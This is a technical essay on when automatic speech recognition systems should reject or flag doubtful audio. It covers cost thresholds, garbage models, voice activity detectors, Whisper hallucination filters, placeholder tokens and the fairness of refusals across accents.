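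| Situation | What the system has to test | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No speech is present | Whether the audio contains a voice | Return nothing |
| The speech lies outside the task | Whether the words match something the product can do | Explain this, or pass the audio to another system |
| The transcript is too doubtful | Whether the whole transcript is probably right | Ask the customer to confirm or repeat |
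| One stretch is too doubtful | Whether each word is probably right | Transcribe the rest and mark the gap |

A system responds badly if it confuses speech it can't recognise with requests it can't handle. When a customer asks the bank for a weather forecast, repeating the question more clearly won't help. A confidence score won't show the problem either, because the transcript may be perfect.

### From costs to a threshold

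For a doubtful transcript, the rule follows from what each outcome costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the transcript is right, $c_e$ the cost of passing on a wrong one and $c_r$ the cost of rejecting. A correct transcript costs nothing. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, and rejecting always costs $c_r$, so accepting is cheaper when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, the recogniser should accept only transcripts with a probability above 0.9. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.5. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is zero and the recogniser should never reject. The framework in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) therefore assumes that a rejection is less bad than an error. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule for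 pattern recognition in general.

Rejecting a right transcript can be worse than rejecting a wrong one, because the customer has to repeat something the system had already recognised correctly. *Confidence and Rejection in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Colton, 1997) allows for this with separate penalties for accepting and rejecting right and wrong answers. Suppose the penalty is 10 for accepting a wrong transcript, 1 for rejecting a wrong one and 2 for rejecting a right one. The expected penalty is then $10(1-p)$ for accepting and $2p + (1-p)$ for rejecting. The two are equal at $p = 9/11$, so the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

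The threshold also depends on what the system will do with the answer. Colton gives the example of a computer that asks whether to delete all files. It should require a very clear "yes" but can accept a doubtful "no", because wrongly accepting a "no" means, at worst, that the user has to repeat the command.

The probability $p$ must account for how often people say something valid. In one of Colton's examples, the sound is 35 times as likely if the recognised words are right as if they are wrong, and 80% of recognitions are right. The odds are then $35 \times 0.8/0.2 = 140$ to 1, a probability of 99.3%. If only 10% of recognitions were right, the odds for the same sound would be $35 \times 0.1/0.9$, or about 3.9 to 1. This gives a probability of 80%, too low to pass a threshold of 0.9.

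Besides accepting or rejecting a result, many products can ask "Did you say …?" Colton suggests accepting the best-scoring results, rejecting the worst and checking those in between. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 for asking, 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, and that a customer who answers "no" has to start again. If $p$ is the probability that the result is correct, asking has an expected penalty of $0.3 + (1-p)$. This is lower than the penalty for rejecting when $p$ is above 0.3, and accepting has a lower expected penalty than asking only when $p$ is above about 0.97. With a penalty this low, asking replaces most rejections and some acceptances.

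All of this assumes that $p$ is accurate, and a recogniser's confidence scores often aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data and tests this on remote-sensing images. The argument applies to speech if the same score corresponds to higher accuracy for a common accent than for a rare one, because no single threshold would suit both groups.

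### Coverage against risk

Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more speech without a transcript. Coverage is the share of recordings that the system transcribes, and risk is the share of those transcripts that are wrong. A recogniser that transcribes only the easiest recording in a thousand may have zero risk and still be of no practical use, so evaluating a rejection method requires both figures.

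Suppose a recogniser gets 800 of 1,000 requests right. If its confidence scores rank every right answer above every wrong one, its risk is zero at any coverage up to 80%. At 90% coverage it must accept 100 wrong answers among 900, a risk of 11%. If the scores are random, the risk stays at 20% however many requests it rejects. Real recognisers fall between these two cases.

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, analyses the distance between a real system's curve and the perfect one, and explains why calibration alone can't correct ranking errors. If a correction changes the scores but not their order, the system can still reach only the same pairs of coverage and risk. Calibration does help an engineer find the point on the curve that best balances errors against rejections. Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy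 stays high, so good accuracy on accepted cases doesn't prove that the rejections reflected real uncertainty.

### Garbage models for speech outside the task

Recognisers of the 1990s particularly needed a way to reject speech because they chose from a closed list of words. Colton describes an automated census that asked callers, "What is your sex, male or female?" The recogniser matched every answer to one of the two words, although 1.6% of the answers in a trial contained neither.

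A garbage model, or filler model, competes with the vocabulary words and can match any speech. In the version Colton used, the recogniser first gives each frame a probability for every speech sound. A vocabulary word gets the probability of the sound it needs at that point, while the garbage model gets a score near the top of the frame's ranking, such as the average of the few highest probabilities. Suppose the four highest probabilities in a frame are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.24. If the vocabulary word "male" needs the most probable sound, it scores 2.5 times as high as the garbage model. If it needs a sound with a probability of 0.02, it scores one-twelfth as high.

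These factors multiply over all the frames, so a word that fits most of the recording wins easily and one that fits only in places loses. A penalty on the garbage model keeps it from winning when the caller says a vocabulary word. But noise or an unfamiliar pronunciation can also lower the ranking of the right sounds, and the garbage model may then win even though the caller said "male", because it measures how badly the vocabulary fits without identifying the cause.

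Colton, Fanty and Cole (1995), in *Utterance verification improves closed-set recognition and out-of-vocabulary rejection*, cut the error rate on this two-word task from 12% to 4.8%. Half of the test recordings contained neither word. The original system rejected an answer when its two best scores were too close together. The new one used a second pass, in which a small neural network for each word confirmed or rejected the match. The recogniser also had a garbage model for background sounds, but the improvement did not come from it.

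According to Colton's thesis, the best networks used the length of each speech sound, the spectrum at its centre, and the spectrum just before and after the word. Using the lengths alone cut the error rate to 7.2%. When the recogniser stretches "female" to fit another word, some of the sounds in "female" come out unnaturally long or short. But each network needs many recordings of its word, which is practical for two words but not for an open vocabulary.

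The 4.8% error rate also depends on the mix of recordings. The researchers used callers' surnames as the invalid answers and made them half of the test. If the same error rate applied to both valid and invalid answers in the actual census, then out of 1,000 answers the system would refuse 47 of the 984 valid ones and 15 of the 16 invalid ones. About three out of four refusals would be mistakes. A system tuned on a test with many invalid recordings therefore needs a new threshold before ordinary callers use it.

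Colton's later work measured the expected sounds against the garbage score instead of treating that score as a competing match. For each frame, it divided the expected sound's probability by the average of the frame's few highest probabilities and took the logarithm of the result. It then averaged these logarithms over each sound, and those averages over the word. This method needs no recordings of the word. It lowered the equal error rate from 22.2% to 5.9% on a set of telephone words and from 32.0% to 16.5% on people's names, compared with a plain average of the raw probabilities. In *A Phone-Dependent Confidence Measure for Utterance Rejection*, Rivlin, Cohen and colleagues (1996) similarly averaged the probabilities of the expected sounds. On spoken company names, this rejected bad matches about as well as a common filler model, but only when short sounds counted as much as long ones.

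A larger vocabulary creates another difficulty because an invalid request can begin exactly like a valid one. In *Garbage modeling for on-device speech recognition*, Van Gysel, Velikovich and colleagues (2015) built a recogniser for about 70,000 common voice searches that was small enough to run on a phone. In their simplest design, each possible transcript had to come entirely from either the list of accepted phrases or the garbage model. An improved design let a transcript switch to the garbage model after any word. If the only accepted phrase is "what is the time", this design transcribes "what is the time in Madrid?" as "what is the time" followed by a rejection mark.

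The improved design did much better than the simple one. An ordinary recogniser that checked its transcript against the list did about as well, and for offline searches it took 2 megabytes instead of 19. The same check suits today's recognisers, which can write any word and so have no closed vocabulary for a garbage model to compete with. A bank, for example, can transcribe the question and then check whether it matches a service the bank offers.

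Van Gysel and colleagues also simulated sending the rejected searches to a larger recogniser on a server. The phone kept 14.6% of the searches, with a word error rate of 9.7%, and the server handled the rest. The combined error rate was 11.1%, compared with 10.9% when the server handled everything. Rejection in this design only makes the user wait a little longer, which justifies a high threshold under the cost rule.

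### Filters for audio without speech

Many products put a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser. The detector scores each short piece of audio, and the software passes on the pieces that score above a cut-off. It usually keeps a little extra audio on each side so that weak consonants at the start and end of a phrase are not lost.

A detector with a low cut-off lets noise through, and one with a high cut-off removes quiet speech, as happened with whispered dictations. Wang and colleagues report that the widely used detector Silero version 5 classified only 61% of clips correctly on a collection of environmental sounds, so up to about 40% of such noise could reach the recogniser. A detector also can't filter out a television in the room, because a television produces speech.

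Whisper's own filter discards a segment after transcription only if the no-speech probability is above a cut-off and confidence in the text, measured by average log-probability, is low. The second condition protects real speech in noise, but it also lets through many invented sentences. For example, the filter keeps a segment with a no-speech probability of 0.7, which is above the cut-off, if the words fit the audio well and have an average log-probability of −0.3. Whisper's software also measures how far the text shrinks when compressed. Repetition loops shrink much more than normal sentences, so a high ratio makes the software decode the segment again with more randomness.

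Another filter deletes phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Zolkepli combined public lists into a single list of 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages. Phrases on the list exactly matched 54% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of recordings without speech, but also roughly a fifth of its transcripts of recordings with speech. People do say "thank you", so a list like this is safe to use only after another test has shown that nobody was talking.

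### Training and steering a recogniser to stay silent

These filters protect a product only if the company running the model includes them. Some researchers have therefore changed the model itself. The obvious method is to train it on noise paired with empty transcripts, which Wang and colleagues did using 105 hours of sounds and music. When they trained Whisper's whole decoder this way, it wrote text for only 0.01% of the city-sound clips, but its word error rate on audiobooks rose to 100%, making it useless for transcribing speech.

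They then trained only the three attention heads that contributed most to the invented text. After five passes through the data, the share of clips for which the model produced text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, and the number of transcripts longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. The error rate on clean audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%, but clean audiobooks are an easy test, so this doesn't show whether the model still transcribes faint or halting speech.

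Steering changes the model's behaviour without training it. Aparin and colleagues collected the encoder's vectors for sounds that passed Whisper's filter as speech and for sounds that did not. If $\bar{h}_{\text{text}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{quiet}}$ are the averages of the two groups, steering replaces each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{quiet}} - \bar{h}_{\text{text}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This moves every recording towards the ones that Whisper correctly treats as empty. The simple version had little effect on Whisper large-v3. The share of non-speech clips that passed the filter fell only from 86.9% to 82.4%.

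A more selective version worked better. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero. Aparin and colleagues found the ten features that best predicted a false transcript, adjusted only those, and converted the list back into a vector. This table compares their results at one and two layers of the encoder.

| Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech clips that passed the filter | WER, clean audiobooks | WER, harder audiobooks | CER, read Chinese |
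|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.9% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% |
| Steered at the last layer | 29.0% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% |
| Steered at two layers | 27.3% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% |

Steering the second layer removed few additional false transcripts and made the errors on speech much worse. The damage to Chinese was severe in both cases. Aparin and colleagues think the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech, so converting the vectors back and forth distorts them even before any steering. The English results do not show this damage. Unfamiliar accents carry a similar risk, because the autoencoder may represent them badly too.

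A model can become quieter simply by transcribing less of everything, including real speech. Zolkepli tested for this by checking the same models on invented phrases and on recordings of a synthetic voice saying those phrases. The quietest public model in the comparison was a version of Whisper that the company Mesolitica trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio. It wrote words for 16.7% of the quiet-room clips, compared with 61.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it returned nothing for 58.0% of recordings in which a word or phrase was repeated several times, and it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the version of Whisper it was based on.

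Only part of that loss comes from the training on silence. The phrases are in 83 languages, and specialising in Malay had badly damaged the model's accuracy in most of the others. Zolkepli's own experiments separate the two causes better. He trained Whisper large-v3 in 33 ways, each both with and without 22,845 synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The recordings added examples of people actually saying phrases such as "thank you for watching" to the examples where the model should leave them out because nobody had said them.

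Adding the spoken phrases reduced false transcripts in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The table shows some of the models. The recordings without speech come largely from a collection of clips on which Whisper large-v3 had failed, so its rate of false transcripts is close to 100% by design.

| Model | Recordings without speech that got words | Spoken phrases recovered | WER on audiobooks |
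|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Mesolitica's model | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% |
| Quietest new model, trained without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% |
| Best new model, trained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The best model also wrote words for only one of the 42 quiet-room clips (2.4%). It still invented words for nearly half of the harder recordings, and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

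These pairs are good evidence that a recogniser needs examples of speech as well as silence, but weaker evidence that the particular phrases matter. Leaving out the synthetic recordings also raised the share of empty transcripts in the training data from 47% to 77%, so any other speech might have helped in the same way. A third set of models, trained with the same amount of ordinary speech instead, would show whether the phrases matter.

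### Rejecting one stretch of a transcript

Rejecting a whole sentence because of one doubtful word discards the other words too. *Cross-Modal ASR Post-Processing System for Error Correction and Utterance Rejection* (Du, Pu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that can remove single characters, segments or entire transcripts. It removes a character if the recogniser's confidence is low, a separate detector finds that two people are talking at once, and an error-correction model has no confident replacement. On two sets of Mandarin recordings with several speakers, the system cut the character error rate from 41.3% to 35.1% and from 45.0% to 39.4%. On single-speaker recordings it made almost no difference.

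The gains partly reflect the scoring. The reference transcripts leave out the overlapping speech, so any character the recogniser writes there counts as an error, even a correct one. The system also doesn't mark where it removed doubtful text, so it replaces misrecognised words with a gap that readers can't see. In the paper's example, the end of one person's complaint about work runs straight into another person's remark about being happy, and a reader could take both for one speaker's words.

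Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, add a placeholder to the recogniser's vocabulary so that it can mark words it can't recognise. They also propose the Reliability-Aware Score (RAS) for evaluating such transcripts. It builds on the edit distance used to calculate word error rate but penalises a placeholder less than a wrong word.

Let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ words of the reference to the first $j$ words of the transcript. For an ordinary word, a substitution, deletion or insertion costs 1, as usual. A placeholder can stand for any number of neighbouring words, at a cost of $\alpha$ for each. If word $j$ is a placeholder,

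$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big\{\min_{0 \le k < i}\big[g_{k,j-1} + \alpha(i-k)\big],\; g_{i-1,j} + 1,\; g_{i,j-1} + \alpha\Big\}.$$

The first term lets the placeholder cover reference words $k+1$ to $i$. The second leaves reference word $i$ as an ordinary deletion. The third is for a placeholder that covers nothing. (The paper prints the range as $k \le i$, which would make such a placeholder free in most positions and contradict the cost of $\alpha$ that it gives elsewhere.) With $C$ correct words, a total cost of $g$ and $N$ words in the reference, the score is

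$$\text{RAS} = \frac{C}{N} - \frac{g}{N}.$$

A perfect transcript scores 1, and a bad one can score below zero.

Suppose a customer asks, "How much did I spend at Tesco in the summer?" That is ten words, and the recogniser gets two of them wrong. With $\alpha = 0.5064$, the value that Huang and colleagues settled on, the scores are:

| Transcript | Correct words | Cost | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did I spend at tennis in the supper | 8 | 2 | 0.60 |
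| How much did I spend at [?] in the [?] | 8 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| How much did I [?] at [?] in the [?] | 7 | 1.52 | 0.55 |

Masking the two wrong words raises the score by 0.10. Masking "spend" as well, which was correct, then lowers it by 0.15, so a recogniser that masks too freely can score lower than one that leaves both errors in the transcript.

Without placeholders, RAS is $1 - (2(S+D)+I)/N$. RAS and word error rate can rank transcripts differently, although Huang and colleagues treat maximising the first as equivalent to minimising the second. Three inserted words in a ten-word sentence give an error rate of 30% and a RAS of 0.70, while two substitutions give an error rate of 20% and a RAS of 0.60. An insertion counts half as much as a substitution because it leaves the number of correct words unchanged. This is odd for a measure of reliability, since hallucinated sentences consist largely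 of insertions.

### How listeners set the weight

Huang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ based on 980 judgements by 42 people about recordings of medical dictations and noisy meetings. For each recording, participants saw the correct text and two simulated transcripts, one with errors and one with those errors and a few correct words replaced by placeholders. They picked the transcript they considered more reliable or answered that they couldn't decide.

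The researchers then looked for the value of $\alpha$ that best predicted these choices. They assumed that the probability of preferring the masked transcript is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is its RAS minus that of the other transcript. The best value was 0.5064, so a masked word costs about half as much as a wrong one.

This formula has no factor for how strongly people respond to a difference in the score. In the ten-word example, the difference of 0.10 gives a predicted preference of only 52.5% for masking the two errors. A version with such a factor might fit a different $\alpha$. The participants also judged reliability in general, without being told what would happen if someone acted on a wrong word, so their answers can't reflect the harm an error could do in a medical prescription or a bank transfer.

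### Training a recogniser to use the placeholder

Huang and colleagues tested a two-stage training method on the smallest Whisper model. In the first stage, they ran the model on recordings with known text, replaced the errors and omissions in its output with placeholders, and trained it to produce the resulting transcripts. In the second, the model wrote eight transcripts of each recording, and reinforcement learning made those with a higher RAS more likely.

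On clean audiobooks, training raised the score by 0.021, from 0.860 to 0.881. Masking exactly the original model's errors, which requires the correct text, would have given 0.903, so training achieved about half of the possible gain. Masking words below a confidence cut-off gave only 0.865. In white noise at 0 dB, training raised the score by 0.266. Placeholders therefore seem most useful when noise hides many of the words.

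Part of the improvement is probably ordinary learning, because the researchers trained the model on noisy recordings, and that can improve a small model even without placeholders. The effect is clear in their test on speech that mixes Mandarin and English, where the score rose from −0.11 to 0.48 and the share of correctly transcribed words rose from 59% to 74%. The trained model also beat the version of the original output with all its errors masked. Training the same model on the same recordings without placeholders would show how much the ability to decline contributes.

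The weight also determines how doubtful a word must be before masking it pays. Suppose a word has a probability $p$ of being right and would otherwise be a substitution. Keeping it adds 1 to the correct words with probability $p$ and 1 to the cost with probability $1-p$, an expected contribution of $2p-1$. Masking it contributes $-\alpha$. Keeping the word is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = \frac{1-0.5064}{2} \approx 0.247.$$

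A recogniser that maximises RAS should mask a word only if its chance of being right is below about 0.25. Huang and colleagues' confidence baseline is consistent with this, as it typically scored best with cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.3. The RAS threshold suits a product in which an error is only 1.33 times as bad as a rejection. If an error is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 0.9.

Changing $\alpha$ within the permitted range can't raise the threshold to 0.9. Even with no penalty for placeholders, the threshold would be only 0.5, because the reward for a correct word equals the penalty for a wrong one. To reach 0.9 with no placeholder penalty, the penalty for a wrong word would have to be nine times the reward for a correct one.

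In the second training stage, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct words on the mixed Mandarin and English speech from 65% to 74%, but also raised the cost per word from 0.247 to 0.294. Huang and colleagues explain that the model learned to write some words it had previously masked, because the current reward for the correct ones outweighed the penalty for the added errors. That may suit a reader who wants a rough record of a lesson, but a voice assistant that can move money would need a much heavier penalty for wrong words.

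## Whether systems should reject speech they do not recognise

The case for letting a recogniser answer "I didn't understand" rests on four premises:

1. A recogniser can't reliably transcribe some of the speech it receives.
2. A wrong transcript that nobody notices costs more than a request to repeat.
3. The system can tell which transcripts are likely to be wrong.
4. The refusals fall on users in an acceptable way.

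The first premise is well supported. The second depends on what the product does with the transcript. The third and fourth are the weakest.

### Speech that recognisers can't transcribe

Loud noise can cover words completely, and current products perform badly when it does. Mansoor and colleagues tested systems on recordings from the public VOiCES collection that were made with a distant microphone and background babble. Word error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the systems missed words. In their other tests, 21 of the 220 clips in languages other than English had word error rates above 30% on all eleven systems, and 20 of those 21 were in Emirati or Saudi Arabic.

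However, transcription often fails more because of the recogniser than because of the speech. Another system transcribed the bank customer's question about Tesco word for word from the same recording. In Mansoor and colleagues' test, 23 of 326 clips had a high error rate on exactly one system. Even the Arabic clips are presumably clear to people who speak those dialects. Part of their error rate may come from the reference transcripts, because the dialects have no standard spelling. A company could also use rejection to avoid paying for a better recogniser.

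That is a good reason to replace the recogniser, but it doesn't justify passing on a bad guess in the meantime. The first premise depends only on the recogniser that is installed. The cause of the failure does affect what the system should tell the speaker when it rejects the speech. Repeating the words will probably work if a passing lorry drowned them out, but it is less likely to help if the recogniser can't handle the speaker's accent, because the accent and the recogniser will be the same the second time.

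### What an unnoticed error costs

The bank's test set contains an example of each outcome. When the system misheard "60" days as "sixteen", the customer would have received a total for the wrong period, with no sign of doubt. When the Tesco question was garbled, the system made no request, and the customer could try again. Haq and colleagues call the second outcome a "retryable stall".

The recogniser produced a wrong transcript in both cases. The language model that later turns transcripts into requests abstained on the second one because the text no longer named a shop or asked anything. "Sixteen days" makes sense, so a check on the text alone would accept it.

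Wrong requests were also much more common than abstentions. On clean recordings, 21.9% of results were wrong. Abstentions made up 16.2% of these failures, or about 3.5% of all requests, while about 18% of all requests went ahead in a wrong form, most often with a wrong time period. Not all of these began with a recognition error, since a language model can also misinterpret a correct transcript.

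One of the abstentions looks unnecessary. A customer wanted a list of recent purchases above £600, but the recogniser transcribed "List purchases" as "This purchase is", so the request read as a statement. The recogniser got the amount and the period right, and the system could have asked whether the customer wanted a list.

Whether rejecting speech does more harm than transcribing it wrongly depends on the product. With live captions, the reader usually can't ask the speaker to repeat anything. Rejecting whole sentences would make captions useless, whereas a reader can often work out a single wrong word from the rest. Replacing only the doubtful word with a mark, like the placeholder that Huang and colleagues trained Whisper to write, suits captions better because it keeps the rest of the sentence.

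People who weren't in the room rely on medical notes, sometimes long after they were written. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* cites an evaluation in which automatic notes had a word error rate of about 7.4%, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. Many of the errors were clinically significant, such as wrong drug names or measurements. The doctor can settle a doubtful dose in seconds while the patient is still there, but a colleague reading the note a month later can't. The review also reports studies in emergency departments where speech recognition took longer than typing, and each query from the system would add to that time.

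Nobody has time to read the transcript before a voice agent acts on a command. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) quotes a man whose phone called the wrong person. He would have liked it to "audibly say who it was calling" first. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) describes a man whose colleagues blamed him for missing important meetings that his voice assistant had put in his calendar incorrectly.

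Refusals cause problems too. Of 22 people who told Mengesha and colleagues why voice technology dissatisfied them, eight mentioned wrong results after a recognition error and seven mentioned commands the system didn't understand. These numbers are small and count complaints rather than measure harm, but they give no reason to think users regard a refusal as trivial. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants described a navigation app that repeatedly failed to understand her while she was driving and didn't know where she was going, which made each failed request dangerous in itself.

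The second premise is therefore most convincing when an error would be hard to spot or undo and repeating the words once is likely to work. It is much weaker when the speaker has to repeat them for the fourth time in a row.

### Whether the system refuses the right recordings

Confidence scores partly support the third premise. In the comparison of nine commercial systems, even with the best cut-off for each transcript, the scores missed about half of the errors, and about half of the warnings were false. Rejecting speech based on these scores would prevent some errors but also make people repeat much that the system had already recognised correctly.

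A transcript with many errors can also be usable. When Qwen3-ASR processed the bank's questions in one-second chunks with a competing talker 5 dB below the customer, its word error rate was 49.8%. Yet 67% of the resulting requests were fully correct, because most of the errors were extra filler and the financial terms remained intact. Rejecting every transcript with an expected error rate near 50% would have discarded many usable requests.

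The bank needs to know whether a few particular words are right. Across 2,703 recordings that mentioned one well-known British retailer, the recognisers transcribed its name correctly 56.3% of the time. They produced 197 different versions of the name and left it out in 24.4% of cases. Comparing the transcript with the shops in the customer's account might correct some of those versions. It can't restore a missing name, but the software could detect that the question doesn't mention a shop and prompt the customer for one.

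Voice activity detectors provide the strongest evidence against the third premise. Mansoor and colleagues tested Whisper on whispered dictations with the Silero detector. When Silero only determined where to cut the recording, Whisper's WER was 10.1%. When Silero also discarded whatever it classified as silence, the WER rose to 51.4%, and 44.6% of the words went missing.

The 16 whispered dictations came from one person, but the effect also appeared in a public collection in which 107 people whisper the same passage. The average error rate rose from 11.5% to 38.3%, and the number of speakers with a rate of at least 20% rose from 20 to 62. Even with Silero's cut-off lowered to 0.2 so that it kept more audio, the WER on the original whispers was still 41.1%.

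A different detector, TEN, did far less damage. When TEN discarded audio, the WER was 10.7% on the original whispers and 14.4% on the larger collection. TEN classified 79% of the short pieces of whispered audio as speech, compared with 37% for Silero, but TEN also let through more background talk.

Discarding audio did have a benefit. On ten recordings without speech, Whisper wrote a stray full stop or "so" six times when it received everything, twice behind TEN and never behind Silero. For someone who whispers a message in a library, that would be a poor exchange for almost half of the words. (The researchers work for a company that sells dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, but they have published their code and transcripts.)

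A detector that discards speech rejects it without telling anyone. Suppose someone whispers "Don't send the contract yet. Ana is still checking it", and the detector removes the first sentence. The remaining message, "Ana is still checking it", reads well but lacks the instruction. If the software had answered "I didn't understand the beginning", the speaker would have repeated it.

Hosted services can lose speech with just as little warning. Each of AssemblyAI's two models dropped at least the last three words from four of the 16 whispered dictations, leaving no visible gap. Gemini's service returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 recordings with babble. A user who sees an empty box can't tell whether the service rejected the speech, lost the connection or received no sound.

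Dropping speech without telling the user is therefore a kind of unnoticed error, and the argument for rejection doesn't support it. A product could keep its detector and still warn the user when it discards borderline audio. Warning about every pause would be pointless, so this too depends on a detector whose scores separate whispers from silence.

### Who gets refused

The fourth premise fails if speakers with rarer accents have to repeat themselves much more than others. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. Haq and colleagues report the abstention rate for all speakers together, not for each accent, and studies of calibration by accent are also scarce.

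The closest evidence comes from models that classify photographs, X-rays and text rather than speech. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let each model decline the cases it was least confident about, then compared accuracy between groups on the rest. One task was to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first. When the model declined half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

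On a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model declined to answer more often. The model was confident in many of its wrong answers about that group, so raising the confidence threshold removed right answers faster than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading cues, and none of the datasets contained speech, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the same problem could easily occur in speech recognition. A recogniser that confidently writes "coal" when someone says "cold" without the "d" would keep that error and might reject other words it had got right.

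In a hypothetical example, speakers with a common accent and speakers with a rarer one each make 1,000 requests, and the system applies the same threshold to both groups. Without rejection, the recogniser gets 900 requests right for the common accent and 750 for the rarer one. In the middle column, the scores are equally informative for both groups, so the threshold accepts 96% of correct transcripts and 30% of wrong ones in each. In the last column, the scores are less informative for the rarer accent, and the threshold accepts 84% of that group's correct transcripts and 60% of its wrong ones.

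| Hypothetical figures | Common accent | Rarer accent, equally informative scores | Rarer accent, less informative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right transcripts accepted | 864 | 720 | 630 |
| Wrong transcripts accepted | 30 | 75 | 150 |
| Requests refused | 106 | 205 | 220 |
| Refused although right | 36 | 30 | 120 |
| Share of accepted transcripts that are wrong | 3.4% | 9.4% | 19.2% |

Even when scores are equally informative for both groups, people with the rarer accent get almost twice as many refusals because more of their transcripts are wrong. They also gain more from rejection, which stops 175 wrong transcripts for them and 70 for the other group. Unequal refusal rates alone therefore do not show that rejection harms anyone.

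The last column is more worrying, although its refusal rate is only slightly higher. Whether rejection still helps there depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. If a refusal counts as 1 and an error as 10, the total penalty for the rarer accent falls from 2,500 to $150 \times 10 + 220 = 1{,}720$. If an error counts as only 2, the penalty rises from 500 to $150 \times 2 + 220 = 520$, while for the common accent it falls from 200 to 166. The same setting would then help one group and harm the other, and the average over both groups would hide this unless the rarer accent made up a large share of users.

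Separate thresholds would not solve this, because the software would have to identify the accent first, and a lower threshold for the rarer accent would reduce refusals but let through more errors. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that gave the groups similar accuracy before the model declined any cases. Declining uncertain cases then raised accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels in the training data, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee equal refusal rates. But the result suggests that a developer should reduce the accuracy gap between accents before adding a rejection option.

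The table also counts every refusal as equally bad, although interviews and surveys suggest that some are worse than others. Mengesha and colleagues asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. All but two said they changed the way they spoke to get better results. Errors left 77% frustrated and about half angry, and five attributed the errors to their own way of speaking.

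*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States. When a system failed to recognise them, 82.8% repeated themselves and 26.5% imitated the assistant's way of speaking. Almost half (49.8%) said they stopped using the technology, including 80% of the mostly Native American participants in Tucson. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

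These studies can't show how common such experiences are. Mengesha and colleagues recruited only people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors, and neither study had a comparison group of speakers with a standard accent. The studies also don't separate refusals from wrong results, so they can't show which of the two people mind more. They do show that being asked to repeat rarely happens just once to these users. Someone the system refuses every week may take the next refusal as another sign that the product wasn't made for them.

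Defenders of rejection can reply that the same people get wrong transcripts without it. Explicit refusals also leave a record that a company can count without knowing the correct text, and a high rate in one region would point to a problem. However, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that when people adapt their speech, developers find it harder to detect that a device works poorly for their dialect. People who give up leave no further records, so a falling refusal rate could mean that the recogniser has improved or that the people it served worst have stopped using it.

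### Alternatives to a plain refusal

A refusal makes the user start again, even if the system had most of the request right. Reading the request back for confirmation takes less effort, and it would have prevented the call to the wrong person. If the software always confirms certain actions, such as payments, it can also catch errors that have high confidence scores. The bank's assistant could begin its answer with "In the last 16 days, you spent…", which would expose that error without an extra question.

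Spoken confirmation depends on recognising a very short answer, which can also fail. The clinical review reports that recognisers failed on more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. Those cues came from conversations between doctors and patients, and a system that has just asked a question and expects one of two answers should do much better. Letting the user confirm with an on-screen button avoids the problem.

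Asking about one word is quicker still. A system that asks "Did you say sixteen or sixty days?" keeps the rest of the customer's question and shows them exactly what was unclear. But the system has to identify which word is doubtful and have the right word among its candidates. If a speaker's accent leads the recogniser to mistake "sixty" for a clear "sixteen", the system may never ask.

A product with a screen can show several possible transcripts and let the user choose. This works well for shop names and contacts, where the software can draw candidates from a list. It works less well for long dictation, because comparing three versions of a paragraph may take longer than correcting one. It also doesn't help when all the candidates are wrong, so someone whose name never appears in the list has to read the candidates and then type the name anyway.

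Passing the recording to a person is the most reliable option for speech that people can understand and the recogniser can't. Professional transcribers make far fewer errors than recognisers on medical notes, which shows how much this can help, but the person needs to know the accent. Human review also takes time and money and raises privacy concerns, so it makes sense for a bank transfer or a prescription but not for setting a timer. Some users already seek human help informally, as 21.9% of Liang and Wassink's participants asked someone else to operate the device for them.

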